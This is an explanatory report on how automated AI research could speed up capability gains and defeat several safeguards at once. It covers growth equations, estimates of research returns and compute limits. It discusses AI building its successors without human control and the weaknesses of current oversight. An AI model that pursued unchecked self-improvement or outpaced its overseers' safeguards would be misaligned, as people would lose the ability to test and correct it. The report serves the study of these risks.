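# Sudden Capability Jumps from Automated AI Research and the Safeguards They Could Break Together

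## What is a capability jump, and which safeguards could it defeat?

A capability jump is a gain in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that arrives much faster than expected from the earlier trend. The idea is decades old, but it became a matter for heads of government in 2026 because AI companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones. If those systems speed up research enough, abilities that would once have taken years to arrive could come within months. The safeguards that companies and governments have built or proposed all need time to work, whether to test a new model, inspect a data centre or pass a law. A jump could shorten that time for all of them at once.

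### AI research automation and software progress

To make a new AI model, a company's staff write code, prepare training data, run experiments to see which changes help, and then train the model on large numbers of specialised chips. AI research automation means AI systems do this work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a *Technical primer* on the subject in November 2026. According to the primer, AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own) already write and run code, fix research infrastructure and run experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

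AISI uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the end point, where the process needs no human intervention. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any contribution AI makes to improving models, and others only for a fully autonomous process. In the broader sense, recursive self-improvement is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the same article that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A company's announcement that it is close to recursive self-improvement therefore means little unless the company defines the term.

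AI can improve AI through hardware advances, which bring more or better chips, and through software advances, which bring better data, algorithms, code and research processes (Chan, Winter et al., 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Software progress is improvement with the same amount of compute, meaning the chips and the calculations done on them. If a new training method reaches the same ability with half the calculations, the company gains roughly as much as it would from doubling its chips. The paper cites estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall, and software explains a substantial part of the rest.

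The two routes also differ in speed. New chips depend on manufacturing and construction that typically take years, while a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software for this reason. The speed may also make progress hard for outsiders to follow, especially since better software involves no new factories or shipments that they could count.

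The argument that such a loop could run away comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

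Good's reasoning doesn't establish how fast an intelligence explosion would happen. Each machine might be harder to design than the one before, or might need months of experiments, so the "explosion" could take a century. Good also began with a machine that beats people at everything, whereas the loop could start with systems that are good at one occupation, AI research. Chan and colleagues describe the explosion in terms of time, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. Whether the loop gets that far depends largely on whether the AI workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of new discoveries, and specialists disagree about whether it would. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop in July 2025 on how far the automation could go, and its *When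 AI Builds AI* records both consensus and disagreement.

### A break, a steep rise and a high level

People who write about sudden AI progress often fail to distinguish between a break in a trend, a steep but continuous rise, and a high level of capability reached slowly. The research organisation METR tracks a common measure that helps tell them apart, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Chan and colleagues, that length at first doubled roughly every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

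Suppose a safety team is preparing for models that can handle tasks sixteen times as long as today's best model can, which is four doublings away. If the team plans for a doubling every seven months, it expects to have 28 months to prepare. If doublings take three months instead, it has only 12 months and loses more than half of its planned time. The rise is steep but still continuous, so a team that tests often enough can observe each intermediate level.

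In a break, the next model would go straight to the sixteenfold level, perhaps because of a new training method, and there would be no intermediate model to study. If the same gain took ten years, the final model would be just as capable and might be just as dangerous, but people would have had a series of weaker models to learn from and time to change their laws. "Capability jump" here covers the break and the steep rise, but not the slow climb.

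It can be hard to tell a break from a steep rise. Companies use their new systems internally first, so steady progress inside a company may look like a leap to outsiders who see only the public releases. Test methods can also mislead. *More compute, more capability* (AISI, 2026) showed that standard tests cap how much compute an AI agent may use, and that raising the cap changes both the measured ability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. A sharp bend in a published chart is therefore weak evidence of a break unless the test conditions stayed the same.

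The evidence for a steep rise is better. AISI found that, on a narrow set of cybersecurity tasks, the length of task that models can complete on their own doubles every few months. It also found that the doubling has become faster over time and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's recent progress has been roughly twice as fast as before, with wide uncertainty.

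### Why pace matters to a safeguard

Every safeguard has a response time, the time between somebody noticing a new danger and a protective measure working. The safeguard holds if its response time is shorter than the warning time, the interval between the first sign of the danger and the danger itself. A steep rise shortens the warning time, and a break may remove it. Either can therefore defeat a safeguard designed for slower progress.

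AISI warns in its primer that speed-ups from automated research could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks, and develop and test safety measures. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a similar worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

Chan and colleagues accept that AI could also speed up the response in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, where attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI systems. They doubt that this holds where defence depends on physical work. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines alike, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to patients one at a time. So the damage from a jump would depend on how much of the response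 is work that software can do.

Some safeguards may fail against a capable enough system, however slowly it arrives. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI told the British prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Slower progress would not make those methods work, but it would give researchers longer to find better ones. A jump adds a second problem by reducing the time they have to do so.

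### Four safeguards and the time they need

Several AI companies have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. They are meant to prevent a company from building or releasing a dangerous system before it has adequate protections, such as tighter security or stricter monitoring. Most thresholds concern a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but Anthropic also has one for the speed of progress itself. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic counts this threshold as met if it sees or expects overall capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be automation rather than extra compute or other inputs. For any threshold to work, staff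 need enough time between tests, and between a worrying result and the next stronger model, to run the tests, debate the results and put the protections in place, which in practice means weeks or months.

Agreements that rely on compute verification would guard against a country or company that promises restraint but secretly carries on. Inspectors would track chips, data centres and what their owners use them for. Such agreements are still proposals. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point to their own plan for an international effort, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would control when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability. Chan and colleagues urge governments to start preparing tools now for checking compliance. Chips are attractive to check because they are physical objects and new supplies take years to build up. That gives inspectors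 years to work with as long as the capability that a given stock of chips can produce changes slowly, but software progress could change it quickly.

A less obvious safeguard is an accurate estimate of how many months one developer or country leads another in AI capability. A government that wrongly believes a rival is close behind may skip safety tests, and one that wrongly believes the rival is far behind may leave itself undefended. In mid-2026 AISI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models on cybersecurity tasks. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such figures are useful for planning only while a month of lead represents a roughly constant amount of capability, because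 if progress became twice as fast, a six-month lead would represent as much progress as a one-year lead did before.

Laws and regulators protect the public where companies' own promises are missing or weak, but they are the slowest of the four safeguards. Chan and colleagues note that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, and would come too late if the work began only after the capabilities had arrived. Britain's timetable is typical. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI able to build itself without human control would be a dangerous tipping point. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes his remedy, an international "Manchester Compact" that he hopes to agree during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Rules can work quickly once they exist. The government's cybersecurity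 bill would oblige operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but Parliament has to pass it first.

### Common-cause failure

The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, notes that AI developers are adopting "defence in depth", which means using several layers of protection. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* lists typical layers: training a model to refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and tracking after release. The safety report compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but the next slice should stop a danger that slips through, as long as the holes are in different places.

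A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several protections that the designers had counted as separate. For example, a hospital might have two backup generators, each of which fails to start in one power cut out of 100. If the failures are unrelated, the hospital loses both generators in one power cut out of 10,000. But if both are in the same basement, and one power cut in 200 comes with a flood that fills it, the hospital loses both in at least one power cut out of 200, about 50 times as often. A third generator in the basement would barely help, because the flood would disable it too.

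A capability jump could defeat the four AI safeguards together, because the plan behind each assumes something about how fast AI improves, and a jump would make all of those assumptions wrong at once. The safeguards can seem independent because different people run them and they track different things (test results, chips, rivals, the conduct of companies). A safeguard with a short response time or a generous margin might still survive a jump that defeats the others.

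## How could automated AI research make progress accelerate?

Economists use an equation to weigh the growth of the AI workforce against the increasing difficulty of new discoveries. It gives the conditions under which the feedback loop would keep speeding up, but current evidence is too uncertain to show whether those conditions hold.

### Round the loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe the feedback loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), starting from an AI system that can do everything a company's researchers do. Training such a system takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the company can use the same chips to run a great many copies. The copies then look for better algorithms, data and training methods. Some of their discoveries reduce the compute each copy needs, so the same chips can run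 more copies. Other discoveries are used to build a more capable successor. In both cases, the next turn of the loop starts with more research labour, even without any new chips.

The feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI still depends partly on people. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's staff wrote their own code in its early days, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files. Earlier technologies also had feedback loops, as when better chips run better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could take over so much of the work of building its successors.

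Automated AI research could have a far larger workforce than the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours, a human working day. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million.

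This estimate assumes that a system as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems, but it might cost far more. Forethought considers a case where an AI system has to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand experts, at least until efficiency improved.

A large workforce speeds up progress, but that alone doesn't keep progress accelerating. Forethought illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two researchers. If the next doubling is three times as hard, it takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. If the doubling after that is three times as hard again, it takes 18 papers,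 which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought calls this a "fizzle".

Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and four researchers write the four and a half after that in just over a month. If the pattern never changed, an infinite number of doublings would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both versions, but the workforce also doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two and slows down if it grows by more.

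### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues describe the same balance with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is software quality. When it doubles, an AI system can do the same work with half the compute, or makes some other gain of equal value.
- dA/dt is the speed at which software quality rises.
- E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for how good and how fast they are.
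- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, a workforce of constant size achieves smaller and smaller percentage gains.

With human researchers, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation changes this, because E then depends on A. If A measures how efficiently AI systems run, doubling it doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can support. So E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives:

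dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c · A^(λ−β), which is the proportional gain per month or year. The growth rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r = λ/β > 1 and call r the returns to research effort. If r is 1, the growth rate stays constant and software quality grows exponentially. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

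The parameter r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Forethought's example, r is about 0.6 in the version where progress fizzles out and about 1.7 in the runaway version.

An r above 1 describes what would happen after full automation, so it doesn't mean that progress is already speeding itself up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general method that also covers the present. For each link in a loop, it estimates the percentage rise in output from a one per cent rise in input, then multiplies these estimates around the loop. The paper's rough calculation suggests the loops are not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, but they are getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors write that the least certain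 link is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A worked example: nine doublings in 17 months

Chan and colleagues estimate how fast progress could become using numbers from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Averaged over three fields of AI research, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the compute needed for training.

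| Doubling | Length (months) | Total time (months) | Software quality (start = 1) | Growth rate (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 128 | 6.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512 | 11.4 |

After about 17 months, software quality has doubled nine times and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes late. After a year, progress is still less than three times as fast as at the start, and the last five doublings happen in the next five months.

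Nine doublings are a 512-fold improvement, which may be more than a fixed stock of chips allows. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) assumes that, after full automation, efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion before reaching its limits. A 512-fold improvement is well below even the low end of that range, but the range is a judgement and nobody has measured it.

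The 17-month estimate could also be too long. It assumes the first doubling happens at today's pace, although full automation would greatly enlarge the workforce at the outset. Forethought roughly estimates that the doubling time at that point would be a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and everything else stayed the same, all nine would take less than four months.

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each new colleague made everyone else more productive. Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too thin to estimate λ and β separately, but hope that their ratio, r, is more reliable. Even with a perfect estimate of r, however, we would know only whether progress accelerates, not how quickly. For example, if λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, each doubling would take 82% as long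 as the last, and a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

### Where the estimates of r come from

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated r from the history of AI research by comparing the growth of software quality with the growth of research effort. They measured quality using estimates of how quickly algorithms had improved. For example, if a 2025 language model needs a third of the training compute that an equally good model needed in 2024, quality has tripled. They measured effort by counting the papers published in the field each year.

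The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.9, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The estimate for computer vision is 1.3, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. For reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the interval is 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort, because it misses the large amounts of labour and compute used in training experiments and because ideas cross from one field to another. For instance, language models rely on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. By their figures, staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, compute 3.7-fold and software quality 3-fold. If compute counts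 for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, r is just below 1.

The estimates from papers are probably too high. Chan and colleagues point out that the data come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when companies train with a lot of compute but fairly small ones when they train with little. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would probably find fewer improvements of that kind.

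Other gaps in the data make the estimates too low. Most of them leave out improvements made after the main phase of training, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools. Forethought thinks that improvements that stack on top of better training algorithms could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly double it again. The second method also leaves out university research, which OpenAI benefits from. Effort at universities has probably grown more slowly than at AI companies, so counting it would mean fewer doublings of effort for the same gain in quality, and therefore a higher r.

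Forethought's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if compute stays fixed. The figures it collects from neighbouring fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. This evidence makes an accelerating loop plausible, but r could be above or below 1. Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

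Ho and Whitfill also warn that the equation itself may give badly wrong results when the research workforce grows by several factors of ten in a few years. Economists developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the worked example, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. On a chart, the curve would climb towards a vertical line that it never crosses, called a vertical asymptote or singularity. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that in real, finite systems, frictions usually slow such growth into an S-shaped curve long before that point. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and adds that even the idealised mathematics makes a singularity less likely than the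 standard equation implies.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from the exponent of A in the automated version of the equation, 1+λ−β. Ord also calls this r, so this report calls it the "growth exponent" to keep it distinct from the other r. Both equal 1.39 in the worked example, but only because β is so close to 1. Whenever the growth exponent is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and heads for a singularity, but in general growth can be faster than exponential without heading for a singularity.

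Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = A log A. The growth rate, log A, rises as A rises, so A grows faster than exponentially. If we write B for log A, the equation becomes dB/dt = B, so B grows exponentially and A grows as the exponential of an exponential. A is still finite at every date, because the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series has no limit. In the worked example, they shrink in the proportions 1, 0.76, 0.58 and so on, and the sum never exceeds about 4.2.

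Growth like this could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues rose. Ord admits that only a narrow range of equations produces such growth. The stronger objection to a singularity is that each round of AI improving AI takes time.

A company has to finish an improved AI system and put it to work before that system can help with the next one. The standard equation leaves out this delay and treats every small gain as if it fed back into research at once. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time, and compares the loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to go round, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI research, each step could last months.

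If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity, however large the gains become. Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many turns to fit into a finite period. Turns lasting half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on would all fit within a year, but turns lasting half a year, a third, a quarter and so on shrink too slowly to fit into any finite period. The gain from each turn can get smaller, as long as the total grows without limit.

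Generation time slows progress substantially, well before the calculated growth becomes infinite. Suppose that improved systems joined the research in the worked example only once every three months, that the growth exponent stayed at 1.39, and that software improved over the first three months as much as a doubling time of 4.5 months implies. Software quality would then rise about 80-fold in 18 months, whereas in the continuous version it passes 500-fold in 17 months.

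Ord expects automation to shorten the generation time, or the time each round of improvement takes, until it reaches a minimum. Some rounds are very short, as when an AI agent redesigns the software tools around it in seconds. But that changes only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and better methods for the main phase of training take months. Growth would therefore speed up as machines replaced people, continue as a very fast exponential, and level off much later.

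The standard equation also implies that a company can speed up progress as much as it likes by adding researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that only so many researchers can work usefully at once. A robot factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it had, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work can raise the limit. If these tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual condition on r still holds. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer, or automation may bring only a higher growth rate that doesn't keep rising. An explosion in Trammell's model therefore still requires an r of at least 1, but even an r above 1 doesn't guarantee it.

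During an acceleration, it would be hard to tell whether it was leading to a singularity. Ord shows that monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% could continue in that pattern forever without producing one, even though it looks like the start of one. The distinction matters less for the safeguards than it might seem, because even a constant tenfold speedup in research would bring a decade of progress each year.

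### More researchers or better ones

Most of these models only cover gains in efficiency, so their AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and points out that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill note that infinite copies of GPT-2, a primitive language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Similarly, Chan and colleagues say that an enormous number of mediocre human researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, gains in intelligence could add more to research than the equation allows.

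A company can turn some kinds of efficiency into capability. When a better training method saves compute, for example, the company can use that compute to train a stronger model. But nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability equals, and Chan and colleagues call their own assumption of a fixed proportion questionable. The existing estimates of r measure training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on how efficiently trained models run. Research may yield different returns for these two kinds of efficiency.

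Intelligence also has no natural unit. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, because Elo rises with the logarithm of those odds. Whether AI is becoming "exponentially" more intelligent therefore depends on the scale used.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that progress can keep accelerating only if AI's capability and efficiency each improve fast enough. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI achieves with a given amount of compute on those tasks, so doing the same task better counts as efficiency. If only efficiency improved, AI would need almost no compute for its own tasks, but the tasks left to people would hold up progress. If only capability improved,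 AI could take on more tasks, but the same chips would have to cover all of them and the number of AI researchers would not grow.

Each condition has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. This gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, the estimate uses METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that still needed people. After removing the part of the trend due to extra compute, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

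The capability figure is the less reliable of the two, because it is based on the assumption that only length makes a task hard for AI. A short task that needs good judgement may be harder to automate than a long routine one. Even so, efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, so the supply of AI labour looks like a tighter limit than the range of tasks AI can do. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

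## Could limits on chips, data or training time stop the acceleration?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, data to train models on, and time to find out whether a new model is better, but the growth equation in its usual form includes only the researchers' own work. A fixed stock of chips is the limit most likely to stop an acceleration, while data shortages and long training runs look more likely to slow it.

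### Chips for experiments

AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which left 10% for the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

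Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading companies, who were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast. The interviews suggested that compute for experiments would probably hold progress back even with 900 times the research labour.

How much a shortage of chips would slow the acceleration depends on whether research labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each needs the other, like taxis and drivers: a firm with ten taxis gains nothing from a hundredth driver. AI researchers could make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments, stopping failures early or learning from smaller models. But if every good idea eventually needs a large test,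 extra researchers will only lengthen the queue for chips.

Economists describe the range between these cases with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is the pace of software progress, with today's pace set at 1.
- K is compute and L is research labour, both also set at 1 today.
- α (alpha) is the weight of compute relative to labour.
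- ρ (rho) measures how easily one input replaces the other. If it is below zero, they are complements.

Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero and Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 2^5, or 32. Software progress would be at most about 30 times as fast as today, even with an unlimited supply of perfect researchers.

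| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

Tom Davidson uses this formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to examine an argument from Epoch AI. Epoch pointed out that labour and capital are complements in much of the economy. One estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch argued that if AI research were similar, an acceleration based on software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

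Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. The economic studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automation could raise research labour by many factors of ten. Studies over longer periods also find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. And the studies look at adding workers, but automated research could bring smarter and faster ones. In a small survey that Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one.

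Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and that better software lets the same chips run more of them. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many tests of models at a given level of ability. He finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. A value in that range would leave the early stages of an explosion largely unaffected. But the range rests mainly on his judgement of what unlimited talent could do, informed by talking to researchers. It also depends on his setting α, the weight on compute, to 0.5. With a weight of two-thirds, a ρ of −0.2 would give a ceiling of about eight times today's pace.

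### Must experiments grow with the largest models?

Reducing the compute that experiments need helps less if the useful ones have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Better software then makes both the experiments and the frontier model they are meant to inform more powerful, so the number of useful experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run must have fallen, yet progress didn't slow. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, suspects that this overlooks how large a "small" experiment has become. Leading companies may run one on hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal effects that an independent researcher would miss.

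*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). This measures how strongly companies shift from staff to compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. Staff and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1, which corresponds to a positive ρ, and complements if σ is below 1.

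The first model uses raw research compute and gives a σ of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies spent a growing share of their research money on it, as they would if it could replace staff. The second model uses the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run, and gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Frontier runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their research money on these experiments, as they would if staff couldn't replace them. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

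So the same data support a runaway loop or rule it out, depending on which kind of experiment matters. The data are also weak. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company and in every year, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments that year, unless "training" means different things in the two figures. If the ratio changed much over the decade, the second model could be badly wrong, because it in effect treats the number of near-frontier experiments as constant.

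### What compute does to the returns

Compute could stop the acceleration even without putting a ceiling on research effort. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, the returns to research effort, were mostly above 1. They also calculated what would happen if there were no ceiling (ρ = 0) and compute accounted for two-thirds of research effort. Doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise total effort by only 26%, which is a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, so the effective returns would be a third of r. The central estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 0.6 for language models and from 1.3 to about 0.4 for computer vision. Even the top of the 90% interval for language models would fall from 3.21 to 1.07. With both central estimates well below 1, the loop would probably fizzle.

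The two-thirds figure is a rough guess based on how companies divide their spending, and it reflects the value of compute only if they divide it efficiently. Forethought gets its range of 0.5 to 2 for fixed compute by halving r. Cutting r to a third instead would give about 0.3 to 1.3. Much of the disagreement about an explosion is therefore about how much compute contributed to past progress.

If ρ is negative, a high r can sustain the loop only temporarily. Progress eventually slows because research effort approaches its ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. In that case, human researchers alone could have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

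Other forecasts need the same caution. An explosion happens in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, for example, but the model leaves out compute for both experiments and training. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

### Software that pays off only at scale

Chips could also limit progress after the experiments are over, if new methods help much only in ever larger training runs. An earlier study estimated that training efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain. They removed innovations from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Together, the innovations they tested cut the compute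 needed by less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for other innovations still gave a total saving of less than 100-fold at small scale.

In experiments with models of different sizes, some efficiency gains grew with compute. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM, an older design for processing text, needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a more demanding level, it needed 29 times as much. Extended to the size of 2023 training runs, the results imply a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain comes from two changes: the move to transformers and a later rebalancing that gave models more training data for their size.

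Much of the apparent stream of discoveries may therefore have been a few discoveries whose benefits grew as more chips were used. The efficiency of recent transformers appears to rise by 63% a year as training runs grow when they are compared with an LSTM, but when they are compared with an ordinary transformer, the same series of models shows a single twofold gain and no improvement after that. If the number of chips stopped growing, these benefits would stop growing too. Companies might also overlook the next such method, because it could appear useless in a small test. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that brought little benefit to the small models of 2019 but became important in large ones.

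Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that the dependence of algorithmic progress on growing training compute could plausibly block an explosion. If algorithms would have improved only half as fast with training compute held constant, r (the returns to software R&D) is half as large as the usual estimates.

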